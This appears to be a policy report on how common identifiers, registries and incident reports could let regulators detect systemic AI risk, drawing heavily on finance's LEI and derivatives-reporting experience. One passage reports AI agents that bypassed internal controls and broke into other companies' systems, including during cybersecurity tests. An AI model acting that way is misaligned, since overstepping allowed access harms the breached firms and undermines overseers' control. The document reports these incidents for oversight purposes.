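# Standardized Reporting That Would Let Regulators See Systemic Risk from AI

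## What regulators would need to see, and why separate reports do not show it

Under standardized reporting on AI, the companies that build AI models and the organizations that use them send authorities information in a common format, with the same names for the same things, so that authorities can combine reports from many companies. One company's report can show that the company had a problem, but authorities can see systemic risk, the risk of harm that spreads across a sector or a society, only in what many reports have in common.

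In late 2026, the pieces of such an arrangement exist separately. The EU and California require certain AI companies to report serious incidents, financial supervisors survey banks about their use of AI, and public databases collect press accounts of AI failures. These schemes use different definitions, categories and forms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared several of them and concluded that the inconsistencies limit how far anyone can compare incidents or learn from them collectively.

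A developer, called a provider in EU law, is the company that trains a model. A deployer is an organization that uses a model in its own work or products, such as a hospital that uses one to draft patient notes. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train them. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions to reach a goal, such as running code or using websites, rather than only returning text as a simple chatbot does.

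### Two meanings of systemic risk

The older meaning of systemic risk comes from finance, where losses spread because firms have lent to one another or hold the same assets. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20 governments. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that starts with an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could do serious damage to the real economy. Under this definition, even a very large loss, such as a collapse in asset prices that makes people poorer, is not systemic unless it also disrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks until they lend less.

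The same guidance gives three criteria for judging how much an institution matters: its size, whether others could supply the same services if it failed, and how closely it connects to the rest of the system. It adds that a cluster of small institutions can matter as much as a big one if they are in distress at the same time, though none of them would look dangerous in its own accounts. Each firm also manages its own risk and return, and has little reason to work out how its failure would affect others.

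The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. A model is legally presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists examples such as easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale.

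The AI Act starts from the properties of a model, whereas a financial supervisor starts from the links between firms. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act's approach is a mistake, because a modest model can do systemic damage if many institutions have built it into critical services. On their reading, the Act would not count that damage unless the risk were markedly higher in the most advanced models. An older model can also drop out of the Act's systemic-risk category when stronger models appear, even if people use it exactly as before. The three accept that lawmakers may want to confine heavy duties to the largest models, for instance to spare small companies, but object that the Act presents this policy choice as a fact about where the risk comes from. The Commission concedes that some models below the state of the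 art may pose systemic risks, through their reach or through the software that others build around them.

The broad sense of systemic risk is more useful for reporting because it covers both a dangerous capability at one developer and a weakness shared by a thousand deployers. A reporting system that covered only models above 10^25 FLOP would help with dangerous capabilities but could easily miss the shared weakness.

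### What an authority would have to observe

Most obviously, regulators would need to see growth in capability at a few developers. Computing power is a rough measure of capability, and even estimating that takes guesswork. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's capacity was equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, and it did so in units of electrical power, which Epoch had to convert. Epoch's 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million, which is too wide to show whether it or OpenAI had more.

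Concentrated ownership of hardware is a separate matter, since the companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train models on them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It had to estimate the Nvidia chips in that total from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use. SpaceX, which has its own frontier developer, also rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. If owners and renters each reported their chips without naming the data center, a regulator adding up the reports would count many chips twice.

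Many organizations' reliance on one model is harder to see and probably more important. Suppose that ten banks each use a different model, and that each model has a 1% chance of failing badly on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail together is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10^-20, which is effectively zero. If all ten use the same model and the fault lies in that model, the chance is 1%, and adding more banks does not lower it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, derives a more general result, that expected losses in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain floor however many agents share a model. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it describes calibration to real deployments as an open problem. Little data is available for that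 calibration. Third parties supply AI for 53% of the most important systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*), but regulators cannot tell from that percentage how many of those suppliers build on the same model.

An authority would also want to notice the same failure recurring at different companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged much the same kind of failure, in which some Claude models broke into three companies' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. The recent cases came to light without mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the policy institute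 GovAI, points out that the public learned of them from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

### The reporting chain

To observe any of this reliably, an authority needs identifiers, registries, reports and a way to join the reports. An identifier is a code that uniquely names a company, model, agent, data center or incident. A registry is an official list of the things that have identifiers. It records set facts about each one, and someone has a duty to keep those facts current. Companies then send reports that refer to things by their identifiers, either periodically, such as a yearly statement of computing power, or after an event, such as a security breach. Finally, the authority joins the reports by matching records from different senders that contain the same identifier.

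Ordinary names are a poor substitute for identifiers. A model can have one name at its developer, another in a cloud company's catalog and a third inside a product, and a developer can change a model substantially without renaming it. Finance built a chain of identifiers after the 2008 crisis exposed gaps in what regulators knew. Cybersecurity specialists have had common codes for software vulnerabilities, known as CVEs, for years. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) contrasts this with AI, where existing incident collections are hard to combine because they have no common structure.

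### One model behind three product names

In a hypothetical case, a developer updates a model, and afterwards the model sometimes reads the comma in a number as a decimal point, so that 1,250 becomes 1.25. Three organizations use the model through products they bought from software vendors. None of the products has the model's name on it.

| Deployer | Product | What goes wrong | Where the report goes |
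|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | NoteWard | A draft prescription has 1.25 mg in place of 1,250 mg; a pharmacist catches it | Health regulator, as a medication near miss |
| Mortgage lender | Lendwright | Applicants with adequate incomes receive refusals | Financial supervisor, as a lending error |
| Water utility | Tidestock | An agent orders 2.4 liters of a treatment chemical instead of 2,400 | Water regulator, as a supply problem |

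Each regulator has one minor event with a ready local explanation: a careless draft, a bad credit rule, or a slip in an order form. None of these events comes near the catastrophic risks that California's frontier AI law targets, which California State Assembly staff describe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. All three regulators would probably close their files within the month.

Suppose that each report also contains the model's identifier and version, such as M-0417, version 3.2. An authority with access to all three reports sees the same code in three sectors within two weeks. The registry lists the developer and the release date of version 3.2, which falls just before the first failure. The developer reproduces the fault and withdraws the update. If deployers also file dependency reports, which list the models and suppliers that their important functions rely on, the authority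 knows which other organizations to warn before a pharmacist misses an error.

The match alone is only a reason to investigate, because if half of all deployers used this model, three unrelated failures would all involve it one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The case becomes convincing because the release date fits, the error is the same, and the developer can reproduce it.

Each missing part of the reporting system would hide something different from the authority. Without a shared identifier, it has three product names and no reason to connect them. With identifiers but no registry, it can see that M-0417 appears repeatedly, but it does not know whom to call, when version 3.2 came out, or whether a different code in a fourth report is the same model under a cloud company's label. If the hospital has no duty to report an error that hurt nobody, the authority counts only two cases and misses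 the most alarming one. Without periodic reports, it does not know how many organizations use the model, so it cannot tell whether the model fails often or is just widely used. And if three regulators each hold a complete report but never pool them, the shared identifier does not help them.

The companies could partly work out the connection among themselves. The developer might connect the cases if all three vendors complained to it, though it would have reasons to keep the discovery quiet and would not know about a similar weakness in a competitor's model. Financial firms already have to aggregate their incidents to find common root causes, a practice that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) rates above anything in the AI-specific rules it covers. But a lender can aggregate only the incidents it knows about, which would not include the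 hospital's. Sidhu and colleagues make the general point that warning signs are scattered among cloud providers, software vendors and users, and that none of them sees everything. They also leave open whether a case like this one should count as one incident or three.

Financial authorities have more practice collecting data than most, but they are not close to making this kind of match for AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates them internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that monitoring is at an early stage. Most respondents gathered data on AI adoption, usually through ad hoc, voluntary surveys of firms, and they had no common definition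 of AI. Many looked for AI vulnerabilities in their general collections on suppliers and operational incidents, where AI-related events are hard to pick out, as the invented lender's report would have been because it was filed as a lending error.

### The main objection

Reports contain only what someone thought to ask for. In the example, an official had to put a box for the model identifier on the form before anyone knew that a comma would matter. Sidhu and colleagues write that a technology-based scheme from before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would put most of today's incidents under "other". Constantly revising the categories, however, would make it impossible to compare one year with the next. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The 2009 guidance to the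 G20 also warns that firms will game criteria that are too specific.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that only limits on shared dependence, set in advance, can reduce it. This seems a good argument against relying on reports alone, but a weaker one against having them, because an authority that wanted to limit dependence on a model would first have to find out who depends on it.

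Later sections test the objection against the record of financial reporting and the AI incidents of 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to reporting systems in other fields that are meant to catch unexpected risks, including the confidential aviation reports that NASA collects for the US aviation regulator. The objection applies more to some links in the chain than to others. Fixed categories are the most likely to miss a new kind of failure. A model identifier is less vulnerable, because it would have connected the three cases whatever had gone wrong with the model. But an authority can link reports only by things that someone has decided to register. If the three organizations had used three different models with the same flaw from the same training data, the model identifiers would have differed and the search would have found nothing.

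## The common identifier finance built after 2008

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for one legal entity, such as a company, an investment fund or a public body. Financial authorities created it after the 2008 crisis so that reports from different firms and countries would identify the same company in the same way. By early 2026 more than 3 million entities had one. A reporting system for AI would need something similar, and the LEI's record suggests roughly what such a code costs, how long it takes to spread and which parts of it deteriorate over time.

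### What nobody could add up when Lehman failed

Lehman Brothers, a large US investment bank, collapsed in September 2008. Like other big banks, it was legally a group of many companies. A firm that did business with Lehman might have lent money to one subsidiary, signed derivatives contracts with a second and left securities with a third. To work out how much it stood to lose, the firm had to find its contracts with every company in the group and add them up. This took Lehman's trading partners a long time, according to Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017). More generally, few firms could quickly total their exposures during the crisis, according to *Towards a common financial language*, a Bank of England paper by Haldane, Ali and Nahai-Williamson (2012).

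Regulators had the harder task of doing this sum for every firm at once. They needed to know which firms had ties to Lehman and might fail with it, so they had to recognize the same Lehman companies in many firms' records without a common code to match them by. In *Collective Action*, Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed (2017) divide the missing knowledge into three parts, "who is who, who owns whom, and who owns what". The three led the LEI's oversight committee in its first years, so their history is well informed but hardly neutral. They trace the same gap to the 1984 failure of Continental Illinois, a US bank.

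### Why earlier attempts stalled

Finance had already solved a similar problem for securities. In the 1960s a share trade could take days to settle, because couriers had to carry paper certificates around lower Manhattan. Under pressure from regulators, the big Wall Street firms agreed on a common code for securities, known as CUSIP.

Codes for companies developed differently, as Couillault and colleagues describe. Data vendors sold their own codes and limited how customers could use them, because they charged for access to the data. Regulators added to the confusion by using different numbers for the same company. A single US firm could have one number from its banking supervisor, another from a securities regulator, and more from tax and state offices. In 2001 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) received a request to explore an international code for businesses. The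 request sat idle for several years, reportedly because ISO could not find a suitable operator. Whichever company got the job would have gained an advantage over its competitors.

A collective action problem lay behind this. Feldberg (2026) writes in *The Value and Challenge of Data Standards in Finance* that each institution bears its own costs, while the benefits go to the whole system. As a hypothetical example, suppose that each bank that switches to a common code spends $1 million, and that each switch saves every one of 100 banks $20,000. If all of them switch, each spends $1 million and saves $2 million. But a bank's own switch saves it only $20,000, whatever the others do, so no bank has a financial reason to switch. Couillault and colleagues cite an estimate that a common code could save multinational financial firms a total of about $10 billion a year, but even savings of that size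 had not been enough to bring one about.

A single government could not easily impose a common identifier. With a national code, firms would still have had to match records across borders, and states were reluctant to depend on a database that another state controlled. The G20 governments therefore asked the Financial Stability Board for a plan, which they endorsed in June 2012.

### What an LEI consists of

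The designers chose a code that carries almost no information, which keeps it simple and means that it need not change when the company does. The Data Foundation, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for common data standards, has the code 254900I43CTC59RFW495. It had no legal duty to get one. Hart (2026), in *254900I43CTC59RFW495*, reports that registration was straightforward and the cost minimal. The Regulatory Oversight Committee, or LEI ROC, which supervises the system for the public authorities, divides such a code into four parts:

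| Characters | In this code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2549 | The issuer that first assigned the code |
| 5–6 | 00 | Reserved, set to zero |
| 7–18 | I43CTC59RFW4 | The part specific to the entity |
| 19–20 | 95 | Check digits |

The first four characters stay the same if the entity moves to another issuer, so they do not reliably show who maintains the record now.

With the check digits, anyone can test a code without looking it up. Replace each letter by a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, and read the result as one long number. Here I becomes 18, C becomes 12, T 29, R 27, F 15 and W 32, which gives:

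254900184312291259271532495

This number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, as every valid LEI must. The issuer ensures this by calculating the check digits last. With 00 in their place, the remainder is 3, so the check digits are 98 − 3 = 95.

If a clerk types an 8 in place of the 3 and enters 254900I48CTC59RFW495, the long number becomes 254900184812291259271532495. The remainder is then 94, and a reporting form can reject the code at once. The check always catches a single wrong digit, because the error changes the long number by between 1 and 9 times a power of ten, and 97, being prime, does not divide any such amount. If the clerk types a letter for a digit, such as O for 0, the long number gets longer, and the check would miss about one such error in 97.

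The test checks only the characters in the code. The remainder would still be 1 if the Data Foundation had moved, changed its name or closed, or if the clerk had copied a different company's valid code.

Each code is attached to a public record about the entity. Level 1 of the record gives the entity's official name and registered address. Level 2, which the system began collecting in May 2017, names its direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that consolidate it in their accounts. To identify what each entity owns, regulators also need codes for financial instruments, such as individual bonds.

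### Who runs the system, and who pays

Companies get their codes from local issuers, which check the applicant's details, collect the fee and maintain the record. Some issuers are public bodies, and others are stock exchanges or data companies such as Bloomberg. The issuers compete but may not make a profit on LEIs. The Global LEI Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss nonprofit that the Financial Stability Board set up in 2014, accredits the issuers, binds them by contract to common rules and publishes all the data for free. The oversight committee, made up of financial regulators and other public authorities from more than 50 countries, supervises the foundation.

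The committee's charter does not have the force of law, because a treaty would have taken too long, and under Swiss law the foundation could in theory ignore the committee's advice. Couillault and colleagues explain how the founders tried to discourage this. The foundation must publicly disclose whenever it does not follow the committee's recommendations, and the Financial Stability Board can remove its directors. As a last resort, which insiders called the "nuclear option", the committee can withdraw recognition, and the foundation might then have to hand its infrastructure and intellectual property to a successor.

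Charging the companies that register, rather than the people who use the data, reversed the vendors' business model. In the United States, a code costs about $50 to $100 to obtain and the same each year to renew, according to a joint rule by US regulators in the Federal Register (2026). Some commenters on the rule also pointed to other costs, such as updating systems and training staff, but there is little hard evidence on these. Hart repeats a GLEIF representative's account of a bank that expected massive disruption and finished the work in two weeks. However, this is only one bank, and both Hart and the representative are advocates for the LEI.

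### From a derivatives rule to 3 million codes

The first big mandate came from derivatives reporting. US and European authorities were setting up databases of swaps, a common type of derivative, and would have counted many contracts twice if the two parties' reports had identified them differently. US authorities also needed to know that Europe would accept codes from a US issuer. Talks stalled at a meeting in Mexico City in June 2013, and the chair called a coffee break so that people could calm down and talk privately. After the break, the committee, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Securities and Markets Authority agreed to recognize codes from several issuers. The first three issuers, one American, one French and one German, received endorsement starting in October.

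Europe then required the LEI much more widely than the United States did. EU Verifier, a website for checking codes, lists EU mandates covering securities trading and securities financing as well as derivatives. *Global LEI Regulations* (2026), published by LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEIs, has 122 entries for the EU, 60 for the United States and 29 for the United Kingdom. The comparison is crude because some of those rules only request or recommend an LEI. According to Feldberg, regulators in Europe and Asia require the code as a condition of doing business, whereas the main US requirement covers swaps. Firms provide an LEI on some US securities forms only if they already have one.

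Adoption was steady but slow. Issuers had assigned almost 500,000 codes by early 2017. In mid-2019, when just over 1.4 million were active, the trade publication A-Team Insight (2019) still called the uptake relatively slow. The number grew by 13.5% in 2025, reaching 2.93 million at the end of the year, according to Kech (2026) of GLEIF. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) reports 3,106,013 active codes at the end of June 2026. India has the most, with about 369,000, ahead of the United States with about 335,000.

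### Lapsed codes and missing parents

The "active" codes include those whose holders have stopped renewing them. The holder and the issuer are supposed to review the record together each year. At the end of June 2026, only 62% of codes were in good standing, and almost 1.2 million had lapsed. LEI Worldwide calculated from GLEIF's April figures that 60% of American codes and 55% of British ones had lapsed, compared with 22% in Germany.

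An authority can use a lapsed code to match two reports, because it still identifies the company, but the code is a less reliable guide to where the company is now or whether somebody has bought it. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) puts duplicates below 0.2% and the average score on GLEIF's own quality checks at 99.99, even though more than a third of records are overdue for review.

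The lapses are probably a collective action problem on a smaller scale. A company pays a yearly fee to renew its code, but much of the benefit goes to the people who look it up. LEI Worldwide suggests instead that the many providers in the US and British markets compete to issue codes rather than to renew them. This explanation fits the United States poorly, because GLEIF ranks it as the second least competitive of the markets with over 1,000 codes.

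The parent data have bigger gaps. Among entities that have reported on their direct parent, GLEIF finds the following:

| What the entity reported | Share |
|---|---|
| No direct parent under the accounting definition | 89% |
| A direct parent that has an LEI | 4% |
| A direct parent without an LEI | 4% |
| Information that is not public | 3% |

Many of the 89% are presumably correct, since a small independent company or one owned by a private individual has no parent in this sense. But the figures do not show how many entities chose that answer because it was easiest. Even among links to parents with an LEI, issuers have fully corroborated only 51%, and 43% are based solely on what the entity reported. Peixoto (2026), in *gleif_ownership*, turned the records of October 1, 2026 into a network of 170,510 links between companies and their parents. The network lists four entities as their own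 parents and includes a few ownership percentages above 100.

These errors are few, but the missing links matter for the problem that Lehman exposed. If a similar bank failed today, its trading partners could identify each subsidiary that had a code. To add up their exposure to the whole group, they would also need to know which subsidiaries belonged to it, and that information is often missing from the LEI record or unverified. Large banks may be better covered than the average company, although Couillault and colleagues noted in 2017 that many subsidiaries of major institutions still had no LEI.

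### The US rule of June 2026

The United States has recently tried to get its regulators to identify companies the same way. Hart reports that the Data Foundation found more than 50 identifier systems in use across the country. The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 required financial regulators to agree on common data standards, including a nonproprietary company identifier available under an open license. On June 25, 2026, nine agencies published the joint rule, which took effect on October 1 and made the LEI their common standard for identifying companies.

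Some commenters had objected that a code with an annual fee is not open, and that American firms would be paying a foreign foundation. The agencies replied in the Federal Register that the license covers the data, which anyone may copy and reuse for free, and that seven US authorities sit on the oversight committee. Both answers seem right, although the first does not help a small firm that has to pay. Another complaint was that some parties, including individuals not acting in business, cannot get an LEI.

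The agencies had proposed the Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI) as a common code for financial instruments. Bloomberg developed FIGI and later handed it to a standards consortium. Supporters liked that it was free, unlike CUSIP. Opponents said that firms had built their systems around CUSIP, that matching the two codes would be expensive, and that Bloomberg might gain an unfair advantage. With opinion divided, the agencies dropped the proposal and chose no instrument code. The rule therefore provides a common way to identify the company that issued a bond but not the bond itself, which is like having a code for an AI developer but none for its models.

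The joint rule also does not require companies to renew their LEIs. The Data Foundation had asked for a renewal requirement, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2026), but the rule leaves that decision to each agency.

The rule did not itself change any reporting forms. Seven of the agencies must now write their own rules, which by law must take effect within two years. They may adapt the common standards or use a different identifier if they find the LEI impractical. As of June 2026, none had proposed a rule, so a 2022 law may not change any form until 2028. The Data Foundation, which supports the joint rule, fears that the agencies will use their flexibility to adopt differing standards again.

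### What made the LEI work, and what limited it

The open license removed the obstacle that had kept the vendors' codes separate. Any regulator, bank or researcher can put an LEI in a database and pass it on, so Peixoto could publish a map of corporate ownership without asking permission. Public oversight made it easier for governments to write a code from a Swiss foundation into their own laws, and it let the US agencies answer the complaint about foreign control.

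Legal mandates seem to have mattered most. Couillault and colleagues credit them with the fast start in derivatives, and report that adoption slowed when other expected mandates did not arrive. In the second quarter of 2026, new codes grew fastest in India, where GLEIF attributes the growth mainly to regulation. India also has a low share of lapsed codes, 15% by LEI Worldwide's calculation, which the company attributes to the central bank tying the LEI to ongoing banking obligations. The share is low partly because many Indian codes are new. Their number grew by 49% in 2025, and a new code cannot lapse for a year. But age does not explain the whole difference, because GLEIF's renewal rate for India is 78.5%, against 57.1% worldwide.

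Requiring firms to obtain a code was therefore not enough to keep the record current, and the oversight committee could not itself impose either requirement. It depended on dozens of national authorities to write the LEI into their rules, and many included it in only a few of them. It also depended on support from senior officials. The 2001 request to ISO failed, whereas the G20 plan of 2012 led to the first internationally recognized codes within about 16 months. Couillault and colleagues warn that without lasting support from senior officials, the staff who do the work lose interest. By early 2017, Couillault and colleagues were already seeing fewer renewals than they had expected.

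## What finance reports about trades and exposures, what it costs and where it failed

An LEI identifies the company a report is about, but doesn't show what the company owes or owns. Authorities learn that from reports of trades and exposures. The largest new collection after 2008 covered derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report these contracts to trade repositories, central databases of derivatives trades. The repositories now receive enormous amounts of data, but authorities have found it much harder to combine the reports and notice what matters in them than to collect them.

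### How a trade gets into the database

Suppose a pension fund and a bank agree on a five-year interest rate swap on €50 million. The fund will pay a fixed rate, and the bank will pay a rate that moves with the market. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), the EU's law on derivatives, each must report the swap by the end of the next working day. If the bank's client were a small manufacturer instead, the bank would report for both. In the United States, only one side reports.

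Each report contains both parties' LEIs and two further codes. The Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) identifies the individual swap. One party creates it, normally by adding up to 32 characters to an LEI, and has to send it to the other in time for both to use it. The Unique Product Identifier (UPI) identifies the type of contract, so all euro swaps with the same basic terms share a UPI, whatever their size. Other fields give the amount, dates, rates, collateral and current value.

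The reports go to a repository, usually a private company, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises. The repository rejects any report with missing or impossible entries, then looks for the other party's report, exchanging data with other repositories if necessary. According to the reporting vendor Cappitech, two reports are "paired" if they agree on both parties and the trade's identifier. The repository then checks whether the pair also "match", meaning that the amounts, dates and other details agree. It gives each authority access to the trades within that authority's mandate.

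If the fund reports €50 million and the bank €500 million, the two reports pair but do not match, and an authority at least knows that one of them is wrong. If the fund makes up its own transaction code, the reports do not pair, and the authority may count one swap as two. In the American system only one side reports, so neither error would show up this way.

### Why so few reports matched

EMIR reporting began in 2014, but for five years ESMA published no official figure for how often the two sides' reports of a trade agreed. Risk.net obtained what was probably the first such figure through a freedom of information request, and reported in *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* that repositories had properly matched only 40% of swaps trades. The average pairing rate in the same data, for February 2019, was 86%, according to A-Team Insight.

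The 40% rate could have arisen even if firms were careful. In the correspondence with ESMA published as *Pairing and matching rates EMIR*, the requester asked whether a match required agreement on every field or only on the 47 that ESMA had designated as critical. If it was 47, and the two sides agreed on each field 98% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all 47 only 39% of the time (0.98 to the 47th power). Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration of how a long form can produce a poor matching rate from fairly good answers. An authority needs to know which fields disagree, because a wrong amount distorts a firm's exposure and a wrong time stamp usually does not.

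Later figures are hard to compare with these. Cappitech reports that 53% of submissions were paired in January 2021, up from 40% in February 2020. The earlier 86% must have measured something else, unless pairing had collapsed within a year. ESMA also tracked differences in the trades that firms reported as still open. By that measure, the gap peaked at 26.1% in September 2021 and fell below 20% during 2022, according to Cappitech's *What is ESMA doing with collected data?*

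The two parties' reports of a trade failed to match for several reasons. Early on, the parties often failed to agree on who would create the transaction code, or one of them sent it too late. Some firms reported each open trade separately while others combined trades into a single position, so one party might have ten records and the other only one. Firms also had little use for the data. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report* (2022) urged them to use their regulatory reports in their own risk management, which would give them a reason to make the reports accurate.

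### What common data elements changed

In 2018 international standard-setters published common definitions for the main fields in a derivatives report, to go with the global transaction and product codes. The EU adopted most of this in April 2024, through a revision called EMIR REFIT. The revision also required a single file format and set clearer rules on which party creates the transaction code.

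Under the new EMIR REFIT rules, repositories at first rejected about 20% of records, and the rate later settled between 1% and 2.5%, according to Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*. The rate had been 1.4% before the change, so the new rules did not reduce rejections in their first year, although stricter checks may partly explain this. Firms also had to bring about 12 million older positions up to the new standard, and by February 2025 they had updated all but 2% of them. The common format has been the clearest success, with repositories rejecting only 0.0047% of files for format problems by the same month, according to S&P Global (2025).

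A valid file may still not match the file from the other side of the trade. The EU's separate reporting system for securities financing, such as loans of shares, used a common format from the start, yet 35% of its transaction codes were still unpaired at the end of 2024, according to S&P Global. ESMA has since begun to send national supervisors regular test results about derivatives. The tests described in ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025) include a count of open trades that only one side has reported, which helps a supervisor identify a specific firm to contact.

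### The US office that was meant to join the data

Derivatives are only part of what a firm owes, so somebody has to combine the repositories' data with reports on loans, deposits and securities. In the United States, Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) in 2010 to do much of this work. The office collects and standardizes data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the heads of the financial regulators, and looks for threats that no single regulator would see. It can require financial companies to send it data, by subpoena if necessary.

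The founders of the Office of Financial Research (OFR) wanted it to be independent, but it became part of the Treasury. Allen recounts in *Resurrecting the OFR* (2021) that the Treasury secretary of the time reportedly opposed the plan, and that a deputy secretary advised the first director "against setting unrealistic goals". Other regulators sometimes resisted the office too. Fees on large financial companies fund it, but the Treasury controls its budget. The first Trump administration severely cut its staff and funding, and Allen's article proposes rebuilding it.

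The office did grow again, and then shrank faster than before. The following figures come from the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027:

| Fiscal year | Spending | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5 million | 111 |
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5 million | 72 |
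| 2027 (estimate) | $62.0 million | 72 |

Early versions of the July 2025 budget law would have abolished the Office of Financial Research, according to Feldberg's *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*. Senator Ted Cruz had introduced bills against its funding in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* The office survived the 2025 law, but the Treasury then told it to shrink. Layoffs announced in early 2026 were to take effect by mid-May. Financial companies pay for the office, so the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit, as GovExec (2026) notes. A bill that Representative Bill Foster introduced in January would set a minimum budget and staff for the office, according to GARP (2026), a risk managers' association.

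The office still exists in late 2026, with the data center and research center that the law requires. But it has closed its Joint Analysis Data Environment, a platform where all the council's member agencies were supposed to analyze data together. It also reports that regulators wrote no financial data standards into their rules in 2025, down from seven in 2024, and attributes this to the administration's deregulation policy.

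The office's most useful recent work concerns repos, which are short-term loans against securities. Regulators could see about $7 trillion of them but had no data on those that two firms arrange directly, without a clearing house. The office's new data collection added more than $5 trillion. Until then, about 15 years after a crisis in which runs on repo lending played a large part, regulators had been missing over 40% of the total now known.

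### The G20 Data Gaps Initiative

The international counterpart is mostly a statistics program. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board made 20 recommendations to the G20 for filling the data gaps that the crisis had exposed, and these became the Data Gaps Initiative. Countries agree to compile certain figures, such as company debts and banks' cross-border claims, on a common basis, and the two organizations report on their progress. A third phase, with 14 recommendations, started in 2022 and extended the work to climate change, household wealth and financial technology.

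One part of the initiative came close to addressing the problem that Lehman had exposed. Supervisors began to pool reports on the largest exposures of the world's biggest banks in a data hub at the Bank for International Settlements, so they can see which banks depend on the same counterparty. The rest of the initiative produces national totals, which can show that a sector's debt is growing but rarely which firm's failure would bring down another. The initiative also has no power to compel anyone, so it moves only as fast as each country's statistical office and central bank.

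### Archegos and the exposure that no bank could see whole

Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and about $2.9 billion at Nomura. Archegos had bet heavily on a few companies through total return swaps. In such a swap, the bank typically buys the shares and passes the gains and losses on to the client, who puts up only part of the shares' value as collateral. Because the client does not own the shares, it does not have to disclose a stake in the company.

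According to a 2022 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Archegos's exposure grew from $10 billion to $160 billion in a year, while its own capital reached about $36 billion. A 22.5% fall in its holdings would have wiped out that capital. Each bank saw only its own swaps with Archegos and had to rely on the firm to tell it about the rest. If eight banks had shared the exposure equally, each would have seen $20 billion and had no direct way to learn of the other $140 billion. Archegos also misled the banks, and in 2024 a jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud.

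A regulator could have added up the banks' positions if each bank had reported its swaps with Archegos's identifier. But in the United States, swaps on individual shares fell under SEC rules that did not require reports until November 2021, eight months after the collapse and 11 years after the law that called for them. US regulators had been receiving reports on interest rate swaps, a much larger market, for most of a decade.

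Europe did have some of the data, because some of the banks had traded through European entities. After the firm failed, ESMA economists Bouveret and Haferkorn analyzed the EMIR reports and wrote in *Leverage and derivatives – the case of Archegos* (2022) that the growing and concentrated positions were visible in them. The problem in America was therefore mainly one of coverage, while in Europe nobody had looked for this pattern in time.

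### Banks that cannot add up their own risks

A report to a regulator is only as good as the records behind it, and many banks' records proved inadequate when Lehman failed. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, issued principles known as BCBS 239. They require banks to be able to combine their risk data accurately, completely and fast enough to be useful in a crisis. The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply.

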